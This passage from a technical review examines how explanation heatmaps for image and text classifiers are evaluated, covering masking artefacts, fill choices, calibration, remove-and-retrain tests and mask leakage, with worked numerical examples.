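This matters for heatmaps because many methods build them by masking. LIME, a popular one, records the classifier's responses to many randomly masked copies of a picture (1,000 in this experiment) and fits a linear model to them. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours and found that the ResNet's top-ranked regions agreed across colours only slightly more than randomly chosen regions would.

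They then removed the top-ranked regions and counted how often the answer changed, using four heatmaps for each network: its own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four did about equally well. On the transformer, its own heatmap did best, followed by the copy's, while the other two had little effect. The test could no longer distinguish good heatmaps from bad ones on the ResNet, so the result doesn't show that the ResNet's LIME heatmaps were as bad as random ones. After they retrained the ResNet with half of the image patches blacked out, its own heatmap did best.

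Dropping tokens may not be completely neutral, since the transformer was trained on complete images. It also explains only part of the transformer's advantage, because the transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet when patches were blacked out, though more than when its tokens were dropped. For convolutional networks, which have no tokens to drop, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) proposes a method called layer masking to reduce the bias.

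### Responses that training never settled

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual statement of the confound is wrong for a single trained model. If a tester replaces part of an input and the model's confidence falls, the replacement caused the drop. A model trained on masked inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

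Their own objection is about what people take an explanation to mean. Someone told that a feature was "important" expects this to reflect what the model learned from its data, which is mostly true for familiar inputs. But the training data doesn't determine how the model should respond to inputs unlike any it contains, so accidental factors have more influence on the response. These include the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's choice of settings.

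They illustrate this with a model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a special mask token and records the change in score. Every result then depends on the model's score for the mask token, which never appeared in the training data for this task. Suppose two such models both give "delightful" a positive score of 0.95. If one happens to give the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although both may have learned the same thing about the word. (The numbers are invented.)

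Their experiments all use text classifiers. They trained new versions on both ordinary and heavily masked inputs, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to masking. The necessity scores also changed a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the words selected by the best explanations from random search lowered the standard model's confidence by 55.8 points, compared with 31.6 points for the model trained on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues suggest that off-distribution inputs make it easier to find some set of words whose removal sends the confidence to an extreme.

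By their own argument, though, the retrained model is a different model. It may have learned to spread its reliance over more words, which would lower the necessity scores even without the confound. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of a score comes from the random seed. So it shows that familiarity with masking greatly affects these scores, but not that all 24 lost points were spurious.

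The point about causes is right, and it clarifies the original confound. Covering the region did cause the drop, but this doesn't show that the drop happened because the model had been using what was there.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Missingness bias may be easier to correct than these results suggest. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) begins with a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out patches elsewhere in the scan changes the classifier's answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across the dataset, masking pushes its answers towards "healthy" even when it leaves the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be, untouched.

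They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without masking. If *p*(*c*) is the share of intact images that the model assigns to category *c*, and *q*(*c*) is the share of masked ones, then

bias = Σ *q*(*c*) × log[*q*(*c*) / *p*(*c*)]

which is zero when the shares are the same. Suppose the model calls half of the intact scans healthy, but 90% of the masked ones. The bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

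Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. It replaces the list *z* of raw scores for all the categories with *Wz* + *b*, where *W* is a table of numbers and *b* is a list of numbers. The method fits *W* and *b* so that the corrected answer for a masked image matches the model's answer for the intact image as often as possible. The fitting problem is convex, so standard training methods won't get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the image removed, because the bias grows with that fraction.

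On one of three medical imaging datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Filling masked regions with the average colour instead of black reduced it only to 0.097, and making the transformer ignore masked patches reduced it only to 0.150. The last figure casts doubt on the idea that transformers can easily avoid the problem this way. Retraining still did better than MCal on the brain scans.

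A classifier that guessed at random in the right proportions would also have zero bias by this measure, but the corrected models weren't just guessing, since they were at least as accurate on masked inputs as the originals. A more serious limitation is that the same correction applies to every image with the same fraction masked. It can undo a general lean towards "healthy", but it can't account for whether a particular black patch hid the tumour or a piece of skull. The correction is also trained to reproduce the answer for the intact scan, which partly rewards answering "tumor" when the tumour is covered, even though a necessity test needs the score to fall in that case.

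The method also needs the raw scores, which companies often don't provide for their vision-language models. *W* can also become very large. Two categories need only six numbers in total, but ImageNet's thousand categories need about a million, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger. Sridhar and colleagues suggest simpler versions of *W* for such cases.

### An image with two pixels

Even a model that handles all unfamiliar inputs correctly may give different test results with different fills. Suppose a model computes *f* = *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ from a two-pixel image, and the image is (4, 1), so the output is 7. One tester replaces removed pixels with zero, and another replaces each with its average over the training data, which is 3 for the first pixel and 0 for the second.

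| Fill | Drop from replacing *x*₁ | Drop from replacing *x*₂ | Deletion area, *x*₁ first | Deletion area, *x*₂ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Averages (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5.50 | 4.50 |

With the zero fill, *x*₁ matters more, and a heatmap that ranks it first gets the lower (better) deletion area. With the average fill, *x*₂ matters more, and a heatmap that ranks *x*₂ first scores better. In a linear model, the drop from replacing a pixel is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the fill. The first pixel is about equally bright in nearly every image, so it contributes a lot compared with zero but little compared with a typical image. Both results are correct, so someone asking how much a pixel mattered has to specify the value it is compared with.

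The choice of fill also favours some heatmap methods over others. The gradient of this model is its weights, 1 and 3, so a plain gradient heatmap ranks *x*₂ first. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives 4 and 3, which ranks *x*₁ first. The zero fill therefore favours the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, while the average fill favours the plain gradient.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of the first half of this. For any linear model, when deleted pixels are set to zero, heatmaps get the best deletion area if they order the pixels by weight times value. Gradient times input, RISE and single-pixel occlusion all do so.

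They also state that plain gradients are optimal when the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, but they have the sign reversed. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to *x*₂ raises the output by 1.5 on average. A good deletion score requires the output to fall, so the best order starts with the most negative weights, which a plain gradient heatmap puts last. In the two-pixel model, the gradient's order gives an area of 8.25 and the opposite order gives 7.75. They are still right that the best order changes with the fill.

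### Eleven fills

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fills. The fills included plain colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The methods' deletion rankings changed considerably from one fill to another. The results were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

The insertion ranking was steadier on the ResNet, but they don't consider this an advantage. They measured how unfamiliar an image is to the model by comparing its internal features with those of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution images, compared with less than half of the deletion score. Insertion starts from an image that is all fill, so they suggest that it rewards the heatmap that most quickly makes the image familiar to the model, and that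 which heatmap does so depends less on the particular fill.

This supports the earlier argument for trusting the first steps of deletion, though less strongly than the percentages suggest. Most of the area under a deletion curve builds up while the score is still high, when the picture is nearly intact. A heatmap does well by making the score fall, and little area is added after that. So the steps that contribute most of the area aren't necessarily the ones that separate a good heatmap from a bad one.

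Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove information while keeping the image familiar. None of the existing fills did both well, and those that removed more information generally produced less familiar images. When they gave the ResNet images made entirely of fill, it assigned most of them to some category with high confidence, so even the fully masked end of a curve may contain evidence for a category.

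The proposed fill is an image optimised so that the features entering the model's last layer are all zero. It looks different for every model, and it gave a better trade-off than the other fills. However, although the whole image produces zero features, a piece of it may not be neutral when pasted into a photograph. Realistic generated fills are the other obvious option, but they also have problems.

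### How reliable is a fill?

Blücher and colleagues judge a fill more simply. They regard it as reliable if *R*, the average area under the curve for a random order of removal, is high.

How odd an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it disrupts a model. Blücher and colleagues filled image regions with a plain colour and tested two ResNet50 classifiers that had been trained differently. The standard one quickly lost confidence, while the other, trained on heavily altered images, stayed confident in the right answer even when much of the image was missing. Vision-language models may also be used to some kinds of masking, since images on the web include censored faces and redacted documents. A black bar could therefore be familiar to these models but still carry a meaning that affects their answers.

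The choice of fill affected *R* most, followed by the number of regions and the choice of model, while the shape of the regions mattered least. Plain colours were more reliable with a few large regions than with many small ones, which fits what Jain and colleagues found. When *R* was low, a random ranking did better than established heatmap methods, so we can probably learn little from such a test.

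*R* conflates two properties that Picard and colleagues measure separately. It is high when a fill doesn't confuse the model, but also when a fill fails to remove the information. A fill that left the picture unchanged would get the best possible value. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge that *R* tracks how much of the original information the model can still use. So a low value is a good reason to reject a fill, but a high value isn't enough to accept one.

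The two groups also disagree about whether the rankings can be made consistent. Blücher and colleagues found that the combined score made them largely consistent in the setups they tried. Picard and colleagues calculated the same score for 12 methods and 10 fills and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They think the score looked stable in the earlier test because that test lacked fills that remove a lot of information.

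That explanation is doubtful, because one of the fills in the earlier test pasted in pieces of other training photographs, and this made the standard ResNet's confidence collapse quickly. The number of methods may also matter, since twelve methods can change places in many more ways than the five methods and one random ranking that Blücher and colleagues compared. Still, the new result refutes the claim that the combined score makes the choice of fill irrelevant. The score makes rankings steadier for some collections of fills, but a paper that reports it for only one fill hasn't shown that its ranking would hold with another.

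### What a matched control cancels

A reasonable defence of masking tests is that testers usually want to compare regions or heatmaps, not interpret a single drop in the model's score. If the unfamiliarity of a black patch lowers the score by the same amount wherever the patch is placed, that effect cancels out in the comparison.

To see when this works, suppose that the drop from masking a region *R* is the sum of an information part *I*(*R*) and a damage part *D*(*R*), where damage means the effect of the fill's strangeness. For a control region *C* of the same size,

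drop(*R*) − drop(*C*) = [*I*(*R*) − *I*(*C*)] + [*D*(*R*) − *D*(*C*)]

The second bracket is zero if the damage depends only on how much of the picture is masked. A general drift towards "maze" or "healthy" would then affect both measurements equally, leaving only the difference in information. Comparing the two measurements has this advantage over reporting the drop alone, and it requires only one more run of the model.

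*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a similar split to estimate the damage itself. It masks the pixels that a heatmap ranks lowest. These should carry little information, so most of the resulting drop should be damage. The smallest such drop across several heatmap methods serves as an upper limit on the damage from masking the same number of important pixels. The paper notes that this limit is exact only if the damage depends solely on the number of pixels masked, and adds a term to allow for their arrangement.

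The comparison can also miss a model's reliance on the cited region if masking any region lowers the score almost to zero. Suppose a model gives its answer a score of 0.90, and blacking out any ten patches lowers this to 0.05. Masking the cited region and masking the control both lower the score by 0.85, so the test finds no difference even if the model relied entirely on the cited region. Something close to this seems to have happened with Jain and colleagues' ResNet, on which a random heatmap did as well as the others. A control can keep a tester from crediting the cited region with a drop that masking any region would cause, but finding no difference may only mean that the masking was too destructive, and masking less of the image might reveal a difference.

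Damage doesn't cancel when it differs between the two regions, as it can when the masks have different shapes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) reports that removing pixels chosen by several heatmap methods changed the output of the classifier VGG-16 about as much as removing random pixels did. The paper attributes this to the many small artefacts that random removal scatters across the picture, which easily confuse the model. A scattered control can therefore do more damage than a compact region of the same total size, and make that region look unimportant.

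*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) addresses this by comparing a picture's heatmap with control heatmaps that the same method produced for other pictures, so that the masks have similar textures and sizes. It measures how much of each mask it can apply before the classification changes. This controls for differences between methods that produce smooth maps and methods that produce speckled ones. But photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a heatmap from another picture will often cover part of the subject too, and the control will then remove some of the information it was meant to preserve.

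The effect of a mask also depends on what it covers. A black patch is barely visible on a dark floor but has four sharp edges on a bright windowsill. One example, again with invented numbers, is a photograph of a dark cat on a white windowsill, which the model labels "cat".

| Region blacked out | Information lost | Damage from the fill | Total drop | Drop minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat's face | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
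| A piece of windowsill | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Dark floor (control) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The control removes 0.05 from each drop, which is all of the damage on the face but only a fifth of the damage on the windowsill. The windowsill still ranks higher, although the model got twice as much information from the face. A white fill would probably do more damage on the face and less on the windowsill, so trying both fills is an easy check. If they ranked the two regions differently, the tester would at least know not to trust either ranking.

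The damage can also depend on the answer being scored. Black squares push the ResNet towards "crossword puzzle", which lowers the score for "flatworm" but might raise the correct answer's score in a photograph of an actual crossword. A control in the same picture would show some of this effect, but an average over many pictures would mix cases where the fill lowers the answer's score with cases where it raises it.

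Comparing heatmaps under the same fill has a further weakness, because some methods build their heatmaps by measuring how masking changes the model's output. RISE and LIME do this, so they give a high score to a region where the fill is especially disruptive, whether or not the model was using what was there. If the deletion test uses the same fill, masking those regions will be disruptive again and the heatmap will do well, while one that correctly ranked regions by their information would do worse. The problem is worse for methods that optimise a mask directly. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* found that such methods are very prone to exploiting artefacts and can learn finely structured masks that trigger them. A random control of equal size wouldn't reveal this, since a random mask is very unlikely to have that structure.

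Testing a heatmap with a different fill from the one used to make it removes some of this unearned advantage. But two fills can disrupt the model in the same places. Black and dark grey patches both stand out against a white windowsill, so a heatmap made with one would keep most of its advantage when tested with the other. Results from Blücher and colleagues suggest that the advantage is modest for Shapley-value heatmaps.

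## Remove and retrain

A deletion test gives a model masked pictures that are unlike any it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues avoid this by training new models on the masked pictures, a procedure they call ROAR ("remove and retrain").

1. Train a classifier on the intact pictures.
2. Use it to compute a heatmap for every training picture and every test picture.
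3. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
4. Train a new classifier from random initial weights on the altered training pictures, and record its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Do this five times and average the results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.
6. Plot accuracy against the fraction removed, and compare the curve with one for randomly chosen pixels.

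Removing the regions a good heatmap highlights should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does. The new classifiers see the fill during training and can learn to ignore it, so a fall in accuracy should reflect missing information. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR concerns which inputs matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones matter to a specific prediction. Because the result describes a whole dataset, ROAR can grade a heatmap method but can't check the heatmap for one photograph.

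The classifier ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact ImageNet pictures. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels, the original classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%. Newly trained classifiers reached 63.53%, so the pictures still contained the information needed for most of the answers the original classifier no longer got right.

### A check on artificial data

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data in which they knew the informative features. Each example has 16 features, given by

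**x** = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + *ε*/10

and the label is 1 when *z* is positive. Only the first four entries of **a** differ from zero, so only four features carry any signal. The noise *η* affects all 16 features, at strengths set by **d**, and *ε* is further noise. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order from a simple linear model, its accuracy soon fell. With retraining, it held until all 12 had gone. They conclude that retraining exposes a bad ranking that an ordinary deletion test would reward.

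There is another way to read this result. The noise *η* is about ten times as strong as the signal, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate it and subtract it. If *ε* is independent across features, the best weight for feature *i* is proportional to

*a*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ × (**a**·**d**) / (**d**·**d** + 0.01)

which is generally not zero even when *a*ᵢ is. So the original model did rely on the 12 features, and its accuracy fell because it could no longer cancel the noise. The new models learned to cancel it using the other four. The ordinary deletion test was right about what the model used, and ROAR was right about where the data held information on the label.

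### Heatmaps that did worse than chance

Hooker and colleagues then applied ROAR to 18 heatmap methods on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Three were standard methods: plain gradients; integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a black image to the picture; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while tracing the gradient back. They report that none of the three beat random removal, whatever fraction of pixels was removed. In their figures, however, guided backpropagation was slightly ahead at 10% on all three datasets and fell behind after that. With 90% removed, a simple edge detector that ignores the model also beat all three methods.

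Two methods did far better than ranking pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared makes 15 noisy copies of the picture, computes a heatmap for each, squares the scores and averages them. VarGrad takes the variance of the heatmaps. Averaging without squaring didn't help. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by averaged gradients lowered accuracy only from 66.65% to 65.02%.

Another version of the test keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after retraining when only a tenth of each picture remains.

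| Heatmap | Lowest-ranked tenth remains | Highest-ranked tenth remains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% | 0.07 |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 67.63% | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% | 2.18 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 11.09% | 63.25% | 52.16 |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.41% | 53.38% | 42.97 |

The removal test ranks VarGrad best of these six methods and guided backpropagation worst, while the keeping test exactly reverses the order. Hooker and colleagues preferred removal because the keeping test separated the methods poorly. The differences between the two columns support their verdict better than either column alone. For the three standard methods, the top-ranked pixels were hardly more useful to a new classifier than the bottom-ranked ones.

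*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason. Many heatmaps give a pixel a negative score when it counts against the category, and ROAR removes such pixels last, even though they can still help identify that category. For example, stripes in a photograph of a tiger might get a negative score because they suggest "zebra" more strongly, but a new classifier could still use them to recognise tigers. When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels by the size of their integrated-gradients score, ignoring its sign, accuracy fell to 6% below the result for random removal.

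Hooker and colleagues had similarly found that squaring a single heatmap's scores, which also ignores their signs, made the standard methods slightly better than random. So the signs largely explain why these methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better. The shape of the masks may explain part of that gap, since Song, Cha and Seo (2026) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR tends to favour blurry heatmaps.

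### The retrained model is a different model

The main objection to ROAR is that it takes the heatmap from the original model but measures accuracy on a retrained one. Balasubramanian and Feizi call the retrained model only a surrogate for the original, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference and respond by considering the possible outcomes. If accuracy drops, they argue, the original model very likely found the removed pixels informative. If it doesn't drop, either those pixels weren't useful to the original model or the same information was available elsewhere.

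The reply can fail when a model has learned a shortcut. Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show a horse and have a watermark in the corner, and the other half have neither. The original classifier uses the watermark and ignores the horse. The tester covers the same areas in every picture so that the mask doesn't reveal which pictures show a horse. The accuracies below are invented.

| Area covered | Original model | New model trained on the covered pictures |
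|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| The corner | 50% | 95% |
| The middle, where the horse is | 99% | 99% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

A faithful heatmap ranks the corner first. Covering the corner reduces the original model to guessing, but a model retrained on the covered images learns to recognise horses and loses only 4 points. ROAR would therefore give the faithful heatmap a poor score.

Suppose a second heatmap ranks the corner first and the horse next, while the faithful one ranks the corner first and empty background next. When the same number of pixels is removed, the new model's accuracy is 50% with the second heatmap and 95% with the faithful one. ROAR therefore scores the second heatmap much higher, although the original model never used the horse. A drop in accuracy shows that the removed pixels held information the new model couldn't recover from the rest, but it isn't good evidence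 that the original model used those pixels.

Song and colleagues prove a more general version of this point with a picture of two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random. The label equals the first pixel. A model is equally likely to use either pixel, and the heatmap correctly ranks the one it uses higher. Removing the top-ranked pixel and retraining gives 50% accuracy if that was the first pixel and 100% if it was the second, or 75% on average. A heatmap that always ranks the first pixel higher contains no information about the model, yet it always gives 50% accuracy after retraining, which ROAR counts as an improvement.

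### Redundant features

Redundancy can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful even when the original model's cue isn't a shortcut. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example of a film review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the original model relied on "great", a faithful explanation marks that word. After the tester removes it, a new model can still learn the reviewer's opinion from "liked", so accuracy might not fall until both words are gone.

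Hooker and colleagues reply that removing several different fractions of the pixels would reveal a sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy of the cue disappears. This works if the heatmap ranks all the copies highly. If the model relies on only one copy, however, a faithful heatmap need not rank the others highly, and accuracy may not drop until a very large fraction is removed. Madsen and colleagues therefore treat a result no better than random as inconclusive, because the explanation may be unfaithful or a redundant cue may have kept accuracy up.

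Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the explanation after each round of retraining. Once "great" is removed and the new model relies on "liked", a faithful method should mark "liked", and the next round removes it. On the artificial data from Hooker and colleagues, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order and ordinary ROAR did not. When the task was to identify patients with diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, gradients beat random removal only under Recursive ROAR.

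From the second round of Recursive ROAR on, the explanations describe retrained models, not the original. Recursive ROAR is therefore a better test than ROAR of whether a method keeps finding what successive models use, but it gives even less reason to believe a particular explanation of the first model. Hooker and colleagues also considered recomputing the heatmaps, but decided that it would take too much computation at their scale and was unnecessary for deep networks.

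### Cost, and vision-language models

ROAR takes a lot of computation even without recomputing the heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five fractions, with the top-ranked pixels either removed or kept, on three datasets. This required 540 altered datasets and, at five runs each, 2,700 trained classifiers. They also needed a heatmap for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran ROAR only on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures, because of the computation required. They too found that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did badly, with no drop in accuracy until they had removed 70% of the pixels.

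Following the procedure exactly for a large vision-language model would mean repeating the entire training for every heatmap method, fraction removed and run. Outside researchers often lack the training data and, for commercial models, the weights. Cai and colleagues call full retraining infeasible even for smaller models fine-tuned (trained further) from a pretrained one, and Madsen and colleagues expected problems with large language models because they are difficult to fine-tune.

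Even if a developer had the resources to fine-tune a vision-language model on masked images and their questions, the new model might learn to answer from the wording of the questions. Frontier models already keep most of their benchmark accuracy without the images, so accuracy could stay high after retraining even if the original model had relied on the removed region. This is the same problem as with the watermark, except that the replacement cue comes from the question.

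Cai and colleagues propose a faster variant for classifiers that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and fine-tunes only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into category scores. With 10% of the data and 10% of the usual training rounds, this is 100 times faster than full retraining on the kept pixels. The fine-tuned model also stays closer to the original, because the frozen layers cannot learn to detect a new cue. However, the new final layer can still give weight to features that the old one did not use.

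Some models may not need retraining. Jain and colleagues trained a vision transformer with half of the image patches dropped at random and compared it with the standard version. They concluded that a tester could drop patches from the original transformer without retraining it. Many vision-language models use transformers to process pictures, so the same approach might work for them. But the experiment covered only image classifiers, so it doesn't show how a model that writes answers reacts to missing patches.

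### Training once on random masks

One way to reduce the computation is to train a single model on randomly masked pictures and use it to test every heatmap method. The masks don't depend on any heatmap, so no method gets its own retrained model. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, blacked out random pixels and small squares in half of the training batches. They then computed heatmaps for the resulting model and tested removing the most important pixels first and the least important first.

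Training with random masks changed the rankings a great deal. On Food 101, the area between the two removal curves for integrated gradients rose from 11.6 with ordinary training to 67.7 with random masks. For SmoothGrad-Squared it barely moved, from 31.2 to 31.3. Integrated gradients, which had failed under ROAR, therefore overtook SmoothGrad-Squared, which had done very well. However, Brocki and Chung use a different measure from ROAR. They track the score for a category, which can rise when they remove evidence against it, so a heatmap with correct signs has an advantage. The extra training lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet and 2 on Food 101.

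Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, use a simpler protocol with much milder masks.

1. Divide each picture into 16 patches.
2. Fine-tune the classifier on ImageNet for 30 rounds, with one random patch blacked out in half of the pictures.
3. Compute a heatmap for the fine-tuned classifier and add up its scores within each patch.
4. Remove each patch in turn and record how far the category's raw score falls.
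5. Calculate the rank correlation between the heatmap's 16 totals and the 16 drops, and average it over the test pictures.

Training and testing use the same balance of intact pictures and pictures missing one patch. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours and only had to be done once for all the heatmap methods. Integrated gradients with a random-colour reference image instead of a black one had the highest correlation of any general-purpose method, 0.255. Grad-CAM reached 0.236, RISE 0.131, and a version of SmoothGrad-Squared 0.075. BagNet, a classifier designed to make its output easy to trace to small patches, reached 0.797.

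The same test on the original classifier, without fine-tuning, gave similar rankings (a correlation of 0.89), probably partly because removing one patch in 16 is a small change. Grad-CAM led the random-colour version of integrated gradients by 0.342 to 0.261 before fine-tuning, but fell behind it afterwards. The protocol misses redundant cues, such as the earlier pair of stop signs, because it removes only one patch at a time.

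The heatmaps and the drops in this protocol both come from the fine-tuned model, which Hesse and colleagues argue closely resembles the original. The original and fine-tuned ResNet-50s differed by 0.049 on average in the probability they gave the correct category, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a different classifier, VGG-16. Accuracy on intact pictures rose from 76.12% to 76.92% after fine-tuning. This is decent evidence that conclusions about heatmap methods also apply to the original model. It is weaker evidence about what the original model used in any one picture, because the two models could differ greatly on some pictures even though the average difference is small.

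*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures with up to 10% of the input removed at random. It then deletes a random half of the region a heatmap marks, up to a limit of 10% of the picture, and measures how much the copy's accuracy drops. If the marked region covers 30% of the picture, half would be 15%, so only 10% is deleted. The test is repeated 50 times with different random choices, and a matching test is run on the unmarked part.

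To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to a heatmap, so they knew the right order of the resulting heatmaps in advance, assuming the original was good. The table gives the rank correlations for Grad-CAM heatmaps when marked pixels are removed, where −1 means the test recovered the right order and 1 means it reversed it exactly.

| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
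| Removal without retraining | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Partial random removal without fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

ROAR did badly on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where it tended to score noisier heatmaps higher. Much of F-Fidelity's advantage came from removing less of the image. Fine-tuning made a clear difference on CIFAR-100 but none on Tiny ImageNet, where partial removal alone already gave perfect results.

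The different-model objection still applies to F-Fidelity, because the heatmap describes the original model and the accuracy drop comes from the fine-tuned copy. If fine-tuning taught the copy to rely on a wider set of cues, a faithful heatmap of the original would look less faithful than it is. The risk is smaller than in ROAR, because random masks don't systematically remove the cue a heatmap marks. In the horse example, the watermark would remain visible in most training pictures, so the copy could keep using it.

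The objection no longer applies if the developer deploys the fine-tuned model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa to handle masked words, with no loss of performance on 16 datasets, so a tester can mask words in the input to the same model that people use. The protocol from Hesse and colleagues would allow the same for image classifiers after one round of fine-tuning.

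## Information leaked by the mask itself

Mask leakage is information about the answer that the shape or position of the removed area carries. For example, if someone cuts the exact outline of a bird out of a photograph and paints the hole black, none of the bird's pixels remain, but the hole is still shaped like a bird. A classifier retrained on such pictures can learn to recognise the holes, so its accuracy may stay high even if the original classifier relied entirely on the bird.

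Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, such as "bird", "dog" and "vehicle", and removed the main object in three ways. They blacked out the object's shape, blacked out the box around it, or filled that box with repeated strips of the surrounding background. The table gives classifiers' accuracy on the altered pictures. Random guessing would score 11%.

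| Training pictures | Black outline | Black box | Box filled with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered in the same way | 70.9% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Ordinary photographs | 55.8% | 34.0% | 43.6% |

Accuracy was much higher with outlines than with boxes, even for the classifier trained on ordinary photographs. Shape probably explains only part of the gap. A box also covers some of the background near the object, such as the branch a bird is sitting on, and the automatic outlines may have left slivers of the object visible.

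### Separating the mask from the remaining pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, work out how much of a retraining result comes from the mask. Let *C* be the category, *M* the mask (a record of which pixels the tester removed) and *x*′ the altered picture. The entropy *H*(*C*) measures how uncertain the category is before anyone sees the picture. The mutual information

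*I*(*C*; *x*′) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *x*′)

is the amount by which seeing the altered picture reduces that uncertainty. With two equally likely categories, there is one bit of uncertainty to remove. More mutual information generally allows higher accuracy. In the two-category case, half a bit puts the best possible accuracy somewhere between 75% and 89%.

The information that the mask and the altered picture give together is the same whichever one we look at first:

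*I*(*C*; *M*) + *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′) + *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

Rearranging this gives the formula that Rong and colleagues use:

*I*(*C*; *x*′) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right, which the test is supposed to measure, is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered picture is known. If the fill is obvious, the mask is visible in the altered picture, so the third term is zero and all the mask's information contributes to the result.

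Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, so the tester removes pixels on the object's side. If the fill is black, a retrained classifier can infer the side from the position of the black patch. The remaining pixels contribute nothing, the mask contributes one bit, and accuracy stays at 100%, which counts as a failure of the heatmap under ROAR. If the fill hid the object without leaving a trace, the third term would be one bit and cancel the second, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

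Leakage can also reward a bad heatmap. If a heatmap leads the tester to cover the top of every picture in one category and the bottom of every picture in the other, a retrained classifier will score perfectly, which is the best possible result in the version of the test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) found a similar problem with networks trained to select the important parts of an input. When there are no more categories than features and the labels contain no noise, such a network can encode the answer in its choice of a single feature to keep, whatever that feature's value.

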